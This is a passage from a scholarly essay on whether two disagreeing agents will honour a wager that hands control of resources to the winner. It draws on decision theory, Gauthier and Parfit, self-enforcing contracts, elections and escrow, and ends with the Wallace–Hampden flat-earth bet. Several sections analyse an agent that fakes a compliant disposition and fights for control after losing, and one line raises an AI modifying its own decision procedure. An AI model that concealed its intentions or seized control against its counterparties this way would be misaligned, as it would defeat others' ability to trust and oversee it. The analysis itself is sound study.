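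If A applies this rule after losing, it still concludes that the best plan for the two of them is its own, with B standing aside, which B believes is wrong. Regan assesses a theory by what happens when agents do what it requires, not when they merely try. Two agents that succeeded in following his theory would carry out whichever plan was right, but A and B disagree about which one that is.

Regan's rule works better if A applies it before the test, when both agents prefer a wager with a compliant loser to a fight. The plan they would choose together at that point requires the loser to comply. So whether the rule favours compliance depends on when A applies it.

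Hodgson allowed that act-utilitarians might have good reason to make a habit of keeping promises. He regarded this as partly giving up act-utilitarianism, because they would be training themselves to do things the theory does not justify. The MIT handout compares such a habit to loving one's children. A parent may help their own child when they could have done more good for a stranger, but a world without parental love would be much worse.

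Lewis describes a similar habit in his essay on toleration. People who live under a long-standing treaty may stop asking each time whether the opinions they tolerate are dangerous enough to suppress. They still have views about the danger but leave them out of the decision. Lewis thinks a utilitarian could have good reason to cultivate this habit. A losing agent with the same habit would still believe that B is wrong but would not consider that belief when deciding whether to comply.

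### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Some theories of rational choice go further and treat such compliance as rational in itself. They assess what an agent does after losing as part of a policy it could have chosen beforehand. In the running example, A and B can each adopt a policy of either complying or fighting after a loss. The table gives A's estimate of each combination before the test, and B's estimates mirror A's.

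| If A loses, A will | If B loses, B will | Calculation | Lives A expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| fight | comply | 0.72 × 100 + 0.26 × 40 | 82.4 |
| comply | comply | 0.72 × 100 + 0.08 × 100 | 80 |
| fight | fight | 0.8 × 50 | 40 |
| comply | fight | 0.74 × 40 + 0.08 × 100 | 37.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by planning to fight, whatever the other plans, but if both plan to fight, each is 40 lives worse off than if both comply. A gains only 2.4 lives by planning to fight an agent that will comply. MacIntosh (2022) gives the same order of preferences for the version that interested the philosopher David Gauthier, where the agents can first make an agreement and then keep or break it.

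Gauthier rejected the definition of rational action as whatever best serves the agent's aims at each moment. As Darwall (2022) explains, he called that view self-defeating in the sense that people who follow it tend to do worse by its own standard. Others will not make agreements with people who would break them. Gauthier recommended constrained maximisation instead. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others it expects to do the same, even at some disadvantage to itself. Gauthier was writing about people pursuing their own interests, but the argument has the same form when both agents are trying to save lives.

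Edward McClennen reached a similar result in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) by considering how one agent should carry out a plan over time. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what it will want to do later and rules out any plan it would abandon. If A and B both choose this way, each foresees that the loser will fight, so they value the wager at only 40 lives. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out, even if it would choose differently if it were deciding afresh. Two resolute agents can make the wager and get its full value of 80. McClennen argued that it is rational to be resolute because resolute agents do better by their own standards.

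Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, applies the idea more generally. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best by its prior and then follows it. The policy specifies what the agent will do after each possible observation, so its actions can still depend on what it observes, but the agent does not use what it learns to choose a new policy.

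In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment from the same year, a being that predicts people reliably tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the being asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the being gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, you know that paying will get you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

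A losing agent is in much the same position if the other party would comply only with an agent that it expected to comply. A's willingness to comply benefits it only if A wins, because B then hands over control instead of fighting. A gave winning a probability of 0.74, and B's compliance would then save about 57 more lives than a fight (97 instead of 40). A gave losing a probability of 0.26, and complying would then save about nine fewer lives than fighting (31 instead of 40). Weighted by these probabilities, the gain is about 42 lives and the loss about 2, so before the outcome is known, a policy of complying is expected to save 80 lives and a policy of fighting 40. Once A has lost, it can no longer get that gain, and it expects complying to save 31 lives and fighting to save 40.

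Updateless theories have a known difficulty in deciding which prior an agent should return to. A real agent learns continually, and its policy may depend on how much of that learning it sets aside. This matters less for A and B, because an agent that trusts the test values mutual compliance at 80 and a fight at 40 whatever it thinks of the two theories. The value of a fight stays the same because A's control and B's control always add up to 100 lives and each agent has an even chance of winning. A would therefore prefer mutual compliance whether it went back to the moment of agreement or to a time before it had any opinion about the theories, as long as it chose from a point before the result.

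Gauthier used his theory to defend agreements people would have made in an imaginary negotiation, and critics can reasonably ask why those should bind anyone. The case for holding A to its agreement with B is stronger because they actually negotiated and agreed on the terms.

### Can a rational policy require irrational acts?

Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to become an agent that keeps its promises, but he denied that this makes it rational to keep them when doing so would leave the agent worse off. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, he pursues this objection through several revisions of Gauthier's view.

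Gauthier at first thought that acting on a disposition is rational if the agent had good reason to believe, when acquiring it, that it would make their life go better. Parfit imagines two men on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and plans to enslave the other with threats. The other sensibly protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it would be rational for the other man to keep the coconut, even though the bomb would kill them both.

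Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view. On the revised view, acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it has made life go better. The man with the coconut can therefore rationally give up the coconut, because he has learned that his disposition is about to get him killed.

Gauthier's revised view also releases the loser of a one-off wager, though his earlier view would not have. People who keep ordinary promises have often already gained from the agreement by the time they have to do their part, but A has gained nothing. Because it is disposed to comply, A now expects 31 lives, and it thinks that without that disposition it would have had 40, from the fight that would have followed. It therefore has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made things worse.

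Parfit thinks Gauthier has to weaken his claim further, because a disposition that helped in the past may be disastrous now. He suggests that acting on a disposition could be rational only if having it is beneficial when one acts. But being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating and may no longer help once they have to keep their word. Someone who could become selfish just long enough to break a promise would do even better.

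His other main case comes from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threats are now pointless. Taking the drug is rational. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier called such acts rational because they help convince the robber. Parfit changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The crazy acts then achieve nothing, and Parfit finds it very hard to believe that they are rational just because a useful disposition produced them.

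Writing about nuclear deterrence, Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis had disagreed, holding that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Parfit sided with Lewis, writing that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the acts that follow from it are unwelcome side effects.

This answer works better for the drug than for a wager. The robber responds to a drug he can see, and the man's later behaviour makes no difference to him. B, however, is trying to predict what A will do after losing. If B predicts well, it will not expect compliance from an agent that will refuse at the last moment. MacIntosh argues more generally that a theory of rational choice must also be plausible where other agents predict one's choices from what they know about how one decides. On this view, A cannot treat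 its compliance as a mere side effect, because compliance is what B is trying to predict.

A defender of Parfit can reply that B made its prediction before the test, so nothing A does now can change it, and that nine lives are at stake. Updateless theorists accept this but still judge A by the policy it follows, while Parfit judges the act by what it will bring about. The numbers do not settle whether a theory of rationality should assess policies or acts. Parfit has the stronger case against the claim that every act from a useful disposition is rational, but a wager gives a more plausible reason than the drug does for assessing the whole policy.

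The disagreement affects enforcement less than it might seem, because Parfit agrees with Gauthier that people should acquire useful dispositions if they can, and B needs A to comply whether or not philosophers would call it rational. The theory could still matter to an agent that acts on its own conclusions about what is rational. Gauthier argued that people could not intend to retaliate if they believed that retaliating would be irrational. Parfit replied that they can sometimes become disposed to do what they think is irrational, though they might need indirect methods such as drugs or hypnosis. An AI agent might instead be able to change its own decision procedure before the test.

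### Knowing what kind of agent one faces

All this helps A and B only if each can tell what the other will do. An agent that seems certain to comply but will in fact fight gets the best result in the table, 82.4 lives. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably. He later gave up this claim, but suggested that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would still outweigh the disadvantages. Parfit asks what those benefits would be for someone who could make insincere promises undetected, and concludes that Gauthier's argument still needs the assumption that people cannot reliably hide their intentions.

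In the example, the agents' judgements of each other would not have to be very accurate. Suppose B correctly identifies A's policy with probability c, is equally likely to be wrong about either kind of agent, and complies only if it thinks A would. A policy of complying is then worth 80c + 37.6(1 − c) to A, and a policy of fighting is worth 40c + 82.4(1 − c). Complying is better if c is above about 0.53, so B has to do only slightly better than chance. The required accuracy is low because A gains little by deceiving B and loses a lot if B detects the deception.

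B would probably find it harder to judge a real agent than this calculation assumes. An agent that intended to fight would have an incentive to look like one that would comply, and a more capable agent might do so more convincingly. If B cannot tell the two apart, it has no reason to treat them differently, and planning to fight is again the better policy for both. A reputation for keeping agreements may help if others can observe it. An agent might also be able to prove facts about its own decision rule.

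Even if A has kept many promises that required little sacrifice, B also has to predict whether it would comply in the unusual case where it believed that complying would lead to deaths. A may not know this either. It could sincerely promise to comply before the test, then see the result and find a reason why the agreement does not apply.

One such reason would be that B would not have complied if it had lost. A constrained maximiser need not keep its word to an agent that would have cheated it, but after a single wager that B has won, A will never see what B would have done. A would need to be very sure that B would have cheated to justify fighting. If B would certainly have fought an agent it expected to fight, a policy of complying is better, judged before the wager, as long as A thinks there was more than about a 6% chance that B would have complied in return. A has to estimate this chance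 honestly after losing, when a lower estimate would let it keep control.

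## Can a wager be arranged so that the loser has no reason to renege?

If B cannot tell whether A would keep a promise, the two can look for a wager that A would honour anyway. A wager is self-enforcing if its loser, knowing the result, prefers handing over control to refusing. The loser's preference depends on how confident it still is, how likely it is to win a fight, and how much a fight would destroy.

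### The loser's choice

Let q be the loser's remaining confidence in its own theory, p its chance of winning a fight, and c the share of the value that a fight destroys. If the loser complies, the winner carries out the other plan, which works with probability 1 − q. If it fights and wins, it carries out its own plan, which works with probability q. If it fights and loses, the other plan goes ahead after all. The loser therefore complies if

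1 − q ≥ (1 − c)[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If A and B are equally likely to win a fight, the loser of the wager has no reason to renege when q ≤ (1 + c)/2, where q is its confidence in its own plan and c is the share of the value that a fight destroys. After losing a test that is 80% accurate, A is still 69% confident in its plan. If a fight destroys a fifth of the value, the limit on q is 60%, so A fights. If a fight destroys two fifths, the limit is 70% and A complies, because with 100 lives at stake it expects B's plan to save 31 and a fight to save only 30.

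The table gives the highest confidence at which a loser still complies.

| Share a fight destroys | Loser has a 20% chance of winning | Even odds | Loser has an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One fifth | 69% | 60% | 57% |
| Two fifths | 81% | 70% | 65% |
| Four fifths | 95% | 90% | 86% |

When fighting is costly, a loser can think the winner is probably wrong and hand over control all the same.

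The agents can also choose a stronger test. For the loser of an even-odds wager to comply, the test's likelihood ratio must be at least the loser's prior odds of winning a fight multiplied by (1 − c)/(1 + c), where c is the share of the value a fight would destroy. If A starts out 90% confident of winning and a fight would destroy a fifth of the value, the ratio must be at least 9 × 0.8/1.2 = 6, so a test that is right about 86% of the time would be enough. B would want some margin, because it may have misjudged A. If A had started at 95%, losing that test would leave it at 76% and it would fight. A lottery has a likelihood ratio of 1, so A would stay at 90% after losing one and comply only if a fight would destroy at least four fifths of the value.

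### Repeating a weak test

If the agents have no test that strong, they may be able to repeat a weaker one. Suppose they repeat the 80% test, with independent errors, and give control to the first theory to lead by two results. Each result for B's theory divides A's odds by 4 and each for A's theory multiplies them by 4, so only the lead matters, not the number of tests. If A loses, its odds fall from 9:1 to 9:16, which leaves it 36% confident in its own theory. It then expects 64 lives from B's plan and 36 from its own, so it concedes even if it could refuse without a fight.

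We can find how often the true theory wins by taking the tests in pairs. Both results favor the true theory with probability 0.64 and the false one with probability 0.04. Otherwise they split, and the score is level again. The true theory therefore wins with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94%. Each pair has a 68% chance of ending the contest, so the average contest takes 2.9 tests. About one in ten takes more than four.

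Before subtracting any losses from delay, both agents expect 94 lives from this wager, compared with 90 from having control immediately. Neither has a reason to break it off halfway. An agent that is one result behind is 69% confident and would expect 69 lives from seizing control without a fight, but 83 from continuing. An agent that is one result ahead expects 97 from seizing control and 98 from continuing.

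Delay reduces these advantages. If more than about 1.4 lives are lost while waiting for each test, each agent would rather have immediate control. But the other agent will not give it that, so the realistic alternative is a fight worth 40. Even an agent that is one result behind should continue testing rather than fight, unless more than about 15 lives are lost per test.

The stopping rule matters as well as the number of tests. A best-of-three contest picks the right theory 90% of the time, but an agent that loses two to one has seen only one more result against its theory than for it. It is still 69% confident in its theory, so it fights. This happens in 32% of contests and reduces the value of the wager from 90 lives to 77.

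Repeating a test also helps less if the runs might share a fault. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that the apparatus is stuck and always favours B's theory. Two results in a row against A then leave it 64% confident in its own theory, not 36%, so it fights. Using two different kinds of test would help more than running the same one twice.

Very confident agents need a longer contest. If a fifth of the value is at stake in a fight, a lead of two results leaves the loser no reason to renege, provided it was at most 96% confident at the start. An agent that started out 99% confident would have to fall four results behind, and a contest with that rule takes about seven tests on average. Enforcement therefore matters most where tests are few, slow or weak. Simon and Ehrlich's bet on metal prices took ten years, and few decisions can wait for three such bets in a row.

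### Contracts that neither side wants to leave

Economists have studied a different way to make agreements self-enforcing that relies on what the parties expect from each other later. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) models a firm and a worker who agree on wages over many periods. The worker wants steady pay, and the firm does not mind risk. Either can leave freely and trade at the current market wage, which varies at random. The worker is tempted to leave when the market wage is high, and the firm when it is low.

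In the best contract that neither the employer nor the worker ever wants to break, the wage stays the same for as long as possible. Each market wage has a range of contract wages around it that both sides would accept. If the contract wage falls outside that range, it changes by the smallest amount that brings it back in. *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, a later overview by Thomas and Worrall (2007), adds a cost of quitting. Each party then stays as long as the rest of the contract is worth at least its best alternative minus that cost. In a wager over control, the destruction caused by a fight similarly makes reneging less attractive.

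Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, asks how much two people with uncertain incomes will share when nobody can force them to. Whoever has the good income today will give some of it up only in return for help later. The harshest credible punishment for refusing is for both to stop sharing permanently. An arrangement therefore holds only if, at every date and after any history, each person does at least as well by staying in it as by keeping today's income and never sharing again.

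In one of Kocherlakota's examples, a fair coin decides each period which of two people gets the whole income of 1. The utility of an amount is its square root, and each period counts half as much as the one before. Equal sharing gives each person a utility of 0.71 every period, worth 1.41 in total. The person who wins the toss can refuse to share and get 1 now, plus 0.5 from keeping only their own income afterwards. That makes 1.5, so equal sharing fails. If the winner gives up 36% of the income instead of half, staying is also worth 1.5, and the arrangement just holds. Equal sharing would hold if each period counted at least 0.59 times as much as the one before. In the published version, *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, Kocherlakota (1996) likewise concludes that patience decides whether the parties can eventually share risk fully.

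A and B could use the same principle if they expected a series of disputes like the first, each over separate resources. If A loses the wager and fights anyway, it gains about nine lives in the current dispute. If that ends all trust, A and B will also fight in later disputes, and each will be worth 40 lives instead of 80. A therefore complies if there is at least a 19% chance of another dispute after each one.

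This works only if A and B never both know that a dispute is their last. The loser of a known last dispute would fight, so the loser of the one before it would have no future cooperation to protect and would fight too, and so on back to the first dispute. A dispute that transfers all control is necessarily the last. In Kocherlakota's setting, nobody would give up anything in a final period. A might still comply, but only because B could be right, which the first condition in this section already covers.

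### When the parties also disagree

The parties in these models agree about the probabilities, but *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns* (Beker and Espino, 2015) lets them disagree. Each agent has its own income and can leave permanently to live on it. If agents could not leave, the efficient arrangement would shift weight towards whoever predicted better, following Bayes' rule as in Critch and Russell's theorem, and in the long run agents with wrong beliefs would be left with nothing. Because they can leave, the weight shifts by Bayes' rule only until one agent is about to prefer leaving. It then stops at the lowest weight that keeps that agent in, so an agent with mistaken beliefs always keeps something.

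Suppose we change the running example so that A and B can divide the resources, each share saves lives in proportion to its size, and a refusal still leads to a fight over everything. After losing the 80% test, A expects 31 lives if B gets everything, plus 0.38 for each 1% that A keeps. A would accept a settlement that left it 24%, because it would then expect about 40 lives, the same as from fighting. Before the test, both agents value a wager with this settlement at about 66 lives, which is far better than a fight but less than the 80 they would expect if the loser handed over everything.

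The result holds only if A must fight when it doesn't settle. If A could keep half the resources without a fight, it would expect 50 lives from doing so and would accept no less than half in a settlement.

Adrian and Westerfield (2006), in *Disagreement and Learning in a Dynamic Contracting Model*, avoid a large debt at the end by settling bets continuously. An owner hires a manager, and they disagree about how profitable a project will be. The owner uses this disagreement by promising the manager more pay in the outcomes the manager thinks are more likely, which amounts to a series of side-bets. A running balance credits the manager for effort and risk as they occur, and for part of any surprise in the project's output. If the contract ends early, the manager receives the balance. The manager is therefore always indifferent between staying, quitting and being fired, however much anyone's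 beliefs have changed.

The balance works only if the owner can commit to paying it. Without a separation payment, either the owner or the manager would certainly want to end the contract early. A wager over all the resources has no smaller sums to settle along the way, so the loser owes everything at once. A final transfer also rules out later bets. Adrian and Westerfield find that selling the whole project to the manager is never ideal when the owner and manager disagree, because it gives up the gains from betting.

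### Handing over control in instalments

Dividing a transfer into small pieces can protect both parties when each has something the other wants. For example, a builder and a customer can alternate stages of work and payment. Either can stop if the other does, so neither risks more than one stage.

The last stage is the problem because nothing follows it. Martin and Schlag (2020) show that splitting a single transaction into a limited number of steps can still work if the parties ignore very small gains, as long as the last piece is too small for anyone to bother cheating on. In the divisible version of the example, if A ignored differences of less than half a life, the last instalment could be at most 1.3% of the resources.

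But handing over control in small pieces does not give A a reason to begin. A gets nothing back at any stage, and it can see that B will end up holding everything. A values that outcome at 31 lives, but it can have 40 by fighting at the outset. Waiting would weaken A's position, because each instalment gives B more to fight with. States sometimes start preventive wars for the same reason, when they expect a rival to become stronger and do not trust it to keep today's terms.

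Instalments would help if new evidence arrived between them. After one adverse result, A would accept a division that left it 24% of the resources. A second adverse result would lower A's confidence to 36%, and A would then give up the rest willingly. As in the lead-by-two contest, A would give up control mainly because the evidence had lowered its confidence, but B would get some control sooner.

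### Why losing politicians leave office

Elections are the most familiar case of people handing over control to opponents they think are wrong. The political scientist Adam Przeworski explained this without assuming that losers feel bound by the rules. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, he imagines that a coin toss chooses the government. The loser would do better in the short run by rebelling, but it complies if it has a good enough chance of winning later tosses and enough to gain from winning them. He describes a secure democracy as one where "all the losers want to do is to try again", as quoted in Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*.

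*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) expresses the argument as a formula. Suppose a party could seize power permanently with probability r, destroying a share c of everything there is to govern. The party prefers elections if its chance of winning them is at least (1 − c)r. If a fifth would be destroyed and the two sides are equally strong, each needs at least a 40% chance of winning elections. A party with many soldiers but few voters will not comply, because its chance of winning elections is below its threshold.

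The condition resembles the one for A and B, with future elections in place of the chance that the winner is right. If there will be no further election, Przeworski's loser gets nothing by complying, whereas A still expects 31 lives. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) describes a Polish communist reformer who, when told that his party would lose a competitive election, replied that what mattered was "what we would lose". Defeated rulers may expect to return to office one day, or to face prison or exile.

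Przeworski also explains why the parties do not agree on a permanent ruler and a fixed division of the benefits. No contract can cover every case, so someone has to decide the ones it leaves out. A permanent ruler could use that power to weaken the other side until the contract no longer protected it. Taking turns prevents this, and a wager that hands over everything for good removes that protection. The evidence he had in 1999 fits the argument: democracies were more likely to fall when one party held more than two thirds of the seats, and they lasted longest when the head of government changed every two to five years. Those patterns could have other causes, and he found that national income mattered far more than either.

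Fearon objects that the theory does not explain why anyone would hold an election, since a coin toss would work as well. It might even work better, because the parties could set its odds to match their strength. The objection does not apply to A and B, because a test brings the loser closer to complying, while a coin toss leaves the loser 90% confident.

Both authors think votes do more than randomise, and their explanations suggest ways to lower a loser's chance of winning a fight. Przeworski treats an election as a count of who would fight on each side, although he says this works less well once war depends on professional skill and technology. A test could serve a similar purpose if the agent that predicted better was also likely to fight better.

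Fearon thinks elections give citizens a shared signal. Each citizen may know privately that the ruler has governed badly, but rebellion succeeds only if enough people join in at the same time. With a public result, everyone knows when to act if the ruler refuses to leave. If other agents were watching A and B, they could likewise use a public test to know when to side with the winner. In the running example, their support would be enough if it cut A's chance of winning from one half to one fifth. The onlookers would need their own reasons to step in, and they could not step in if the wager covered all the resources anyone had.

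### Paying to withdraw

An agreement can also let either party withdraw by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, designed such contracts for software agents. The contract ranges from meaningless at a penalty of zero to binding at a very high one. The parties need not list every event that might justify withdrawal, or verify events that only one of them can see.

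In their main example, a contractor wants a task done and a contractee could do it, but each may later receive a better offer. The contractor's best outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the contractee's anything from 0 to 110. No price for a binding contract would suit both, because the contractor expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the contractee expects to earn 55. If the price is 52.5 and backing out carries a penalty of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the contractee, the contractor expects to pay about 46 instead of 50, and the contractee expects to earn about 62 instead of 55.

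Agents in this position hesitate to withdraw. A contractee that must decide first could profit from leaving for any offer above 72.5, the price plus its penalty. It waits for an offer above 87 because, if it stays, the contractor may then withdraw, which would free the contractee and pay it 30. As a result, some contracts continue even though both parties would be better off ending them. Sandholm and Lesser prove that the option to withdraw can still be worth having.

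A similar clause could improve a wager over control. Suppose the loser may keep control if it pays a penalty that it values at 60 lives. At 69% confidence, A would expect to gain only 38 lives by keeping control, so it would give up control. If new evidence had meanwhile raised its confidence to 99%, it would expect to gain 98 lives and would pay the penalty. A loser that still disagreed with the outcome would therefore comply unless it had learned something important.

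Finding a penalty that deters A is harder. Sandholm and Lesser's agents each want money for themselves, and the paper notes that earlier systems of cooperative agents allowed cancellation without compensation. A payment to B, like a fine, leaves A no worse off if the two agree on how to use the resources. A penalty deters A only if A expects B to waste the money, or if both of them lose it.

Sandholm and Lesser also assume that an agent that withdraws will pay the penalty. A loser willing to fight for control may refuse to pay it. If the loser does hand over control and the transfer is final, it can no longer withdraw, even by paying. B can rely on the penalty only if A puts the payment where A can't take it back before the test begins.

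## Can deposits and escrow hold the loser to the result?

Before the test, A and B could each give a third party a deposit, which an agent gets back unless it reneges. The loser could still refuse to give up control, but it would forfeit the deposit. A and B could instead put the stake itself, the disputed resources, into escrow. The third party would then pass the stake to the winner, and the loser would have nothing to withhold.

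### Hostages and collateral

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why anyone would want to be open to punishment. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because people believe a company's promises when they can make it pay for breaking them.

That kind of punishment needs a court. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considers what parties can do without one. He writes that enforcement requires an authority able to punish and some way to tell when punishment is due. Without an authority, the parties can supply the penalty themselves, as when a king sends his daughter to live with an enemy as a hostage. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applies the idea of hostages to trade and finds that believable promises mostly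 accompany specialised investments that a firm cannot easily reverse. Collateral for a loan works much like a hostage, except that the lender can also use what it seizes.

A hostage protects its holder only if the giver would hate to lose it, and the holder may have no way to check. Schelling's king, who offers his daughter as a hostage, may be unable to convince his enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her. A and B avoid this problem because each knows what the other values, but they face another because both value the hostage. One objection, from some economics study notes on Williamson's paper, is that a hostage works only if the holder would find it worthwhile to carry out the penalty after the other side has broken its promise.

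### How large a deposit would have to be

Suppose again that lives saved are proportional to the resources used. After losing the 80% test, A expects keeping the stake to save 69 lives and handing it over to save 31. In the simplest case, A can keep the stake without a fight, so it expects reneging to save 38 more lives.

Now suppose B receives A's deposit if A reneges and spends it on B's plan, which A doubts but does not think worthless. By A's estimate, a deposit a tenth the size of the stake would save 6.9 lives if spent on A's plan and 3.1 if spent on B's, so forfeiting it would mean 3.8 fewer lives saved. That loss is a tenth of what A gains by keeping the stake, so the deposit must be as large as the stake to cancel the whole gain. A stronger test shrinks the gain and the penalty in the same proportion, so it does not reduce the required deposit unless it brings the loser's confidence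 down to 50%.

If the holder destroys the deposit instead, A loses the full 6.9 lives for each tenth of the stake it deposited. A deposit of about 56% of the stake is then enough (0.56 × 69 is about 38). The table also includes the case where reneging leads to the usual fight over the stake, from which A expects 40 lives.

| What happens to A's deposit if A reneges | Deposit needed if A could keep the stake without a fight | Deposit needed if reneging leads to a fight |
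|---|---|---|
| B receives it | 100% of the stake | 24% of the stake |
| The holder destroys it | 56% of the stake | 13% of the stake |

Transfers between selfish agents can do much more. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) designed contracts in which agents promise each other shares of their future rewards. In one example, villagers who log the same forest agree to share part of the wood they cut, so each has less reason to cut too much. If two agents give each other half of their rewards, both want the largest possible total. A and B already want that, so such a contract would change nothing. The smaller deposit would be enough for A and B only if their contract could destroy rewards, and Willis and colleagues exclude such contracts.

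But nobody will want to destroy the deposit when the time comes. Suppose A reneges when the holder has a deposit worth 56% of the stake. B is now 97% confident in its own theory, so it expects the deposit to save 54 lives on its own plan and one or two on A's. A expects it to save 38 lives on A's plan and 17 on B's. Both would rather the holder give the deposit to either plan than destroy it, and they can ask the holder to relent. If A foresees that the holder will give the deposit to B instead, it expects to save 17 more lives by reneging than by complying.

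Schelling described the same weakness in his essay on bargaining. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000, so he makes a bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling calls such a penalty a "transfer cost" as opposed to a "real cost", because the money would only change hands and everyone involved can agree to cancel the penalty. He suggests betting with many people, so that it costs too much to gather them all to renegotiate, or with an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

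Another remedy is to choose a punisher with its own reasons to punish. Schelling mentions giving the job to sadists. He also quotes an old history of India on the Bhats and Charans, revered bards who guaranteed agreements between chiefs. If a chief broke his word, the guarantor would gash his own limbs, and might then kill himself or his child. The bards carried out these threats because the standing of their caste depended on it. A and B could choose a holder that did not care about saving lives, or one that cared more about its reputation than about saving lives. They would then have to trust it with resources worth more than half of everything in dispute.

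They could also choose the deposit more carefully. Suppose A deposits equipment that is useful only for A's plan, which A expects to save 38 lives. B gives A's theory a 3% chance, so by its estimate destroying the equipment would lose only one or two lives, and B has no other use for it. B would still slightly prefer to return it, but a modest concern for its reputation could outweigh that preference. The disagreement that tempts A to renege therefore also lets them find a deposit that A values far more than B does. But if A's theory is true, carrying out the threat destroys equipment that would have saved many lives.

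A deposit requires a holder that both agents trust and resources outside the wager. If A and B are wagering everything they have, they have nothing left to deposit, but they could give the holder the stake itself. A dishonest holder might steal the stake and save nobody. The wager is worth 80 lives with an honest holder and a fight is worth 40, so A and B should still prefer the wager if they think the chance of theft is below one half.

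### A wager on the shape of the earth

One of the best-documented wagers with an escrowed stake went badly wrong. In January 1870 John Hampden, who believed the earth was flat, advertised in the journal Scientific Opinion. He offered to stake up to £500 (roughly £75,000 today, according to the Law Gazette) that nobody could show a convex railway, canal or lake to the satisfaction of "any intelligent referee". Alfred Russel Wallace, co-discoverer of natural selection with Darwin, accepted. Wallace recalled that he had first consulted the geologist Charles Lyell, who thought a plain demonstration might stop "these foolish people".

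Wallace and Hampden each paid £500 into Coutts's bank, and John Henry Walsh, editor of the Field, was to pay out the £1,000. Scientific Opinion's *The Convexity of Water Painfully Demonstrated* prints the agreement. Wallace had until 15 March to prove the curvature to the satisfaction of Walsh and Hampden's referee, William Carpenter, or of an umpire if those two differed. The agreement provided for the death of either party and for weather too bad for a telescope, but not for the loser asking for his money back.

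Wallace used a straight six-mile stretch of the Old Bedford canal with a bridge at each end. He set up a telescope on one bridge and a black band on the other, at the same height above the water. Halfway between them he put a pole with two discs, the upper one at that height and the other four feet lower. Through the telescope, the upper disc would cover the band if the surface was flat and appear about five feet above the band if it was curved. Hampden, Carpenter and Walsh all saw a diagram of the two possible results beforehand and agreed that it was right.

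The disc appeared well above the band. Carpenter signed a sketch of the view as correct, but said it proved nothing because the telescope was not level and had no cross-hair. Wallace then borrowed a surveyor's level, which has one. Through it, both distant marks appeared below the cross-hair, the farther one lower still, as they should on a curved surface. According to Wallace, Carpenter cried "Beautiful! Beautiful!" and jumped for joy, because he thought the marks were in a straight line and the earth was therefore flat. Hampden declined to look through either telescope and said he trusted Carpenter. Carpenter's report, *The Convexity of Water*, gives nearly the same dimensions for the apparatus as Wallace does. The two sides agreed on the test and the sketches but drew opposite conclusions.

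Walsh could not stay for the experiment, so a local surgeon named Coulcher took his place as referee. Coulcher found for Wallace and Carpenter found for Hampden, so both sides agreed to let Walsh decide. He read the two reports, found that Wallace had proved a curvature of about five feet, and let Carpenter submit a long argument against this. He then wrote to Hampden that he would pay Wallace on a certain day unless Hampden could give him a reason not to. Hampden demanded his £500 back, but Walsh paid Wallace the full £1,000.

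In April Hampden complained of a "scandalously precipitate verdict" in a letter that the Weston-super-Mare Gazette published as *The Bedford River Survey*. For the next fifteen years he denounced Wallace as a thief and a swindler in letters to Wallace's friends, neighbours and scientific societies. He wrote to Wallace's wife that her husband might one day come home with his bones smashed to pulp. Courts sent him to prison three times. Wallace won £600 in damages for libel but could not collect it, because Hampden had transferred his property to his son-in-law.

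Hampden also sued Walsh for the £500, and in January 1876 the Queen's Bench Division ruled for him in *Hampden v. Walsh*. An Act of 1845 had made all wagers void and barred lawsuits to recover money won on a wager or deposited to await its result. Earlier courts had applied this bar to winners claiming the other side's deposit, but had let depositors reclaim their own money until the stakeholder paid it over, even after losing. Chief Justice Cockburn followed those decisions. He regarded a stakeholder as primarily the depositor's agent, who may deal with the money only while the depositor's permission lasts. Walsh's counsel argued that the two men had agreed to settle a question of science. The court replied that Hampden's object had been "to back his own opinion", and that the written agreement used the word "wager".

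Wallace had promised to cover any loss to Walsh, so he had to repay the stake. He offset part of it against the libel damages, but his other legal costs left him considerably worse off than if he had never accepted the challenge. He thought Walsh had made a great mistake by writing to Hampden before paying. Neither Wallace nor Walsh had known that a loser could reclaim his stake, although Walsh had decided and paid out many wagers.

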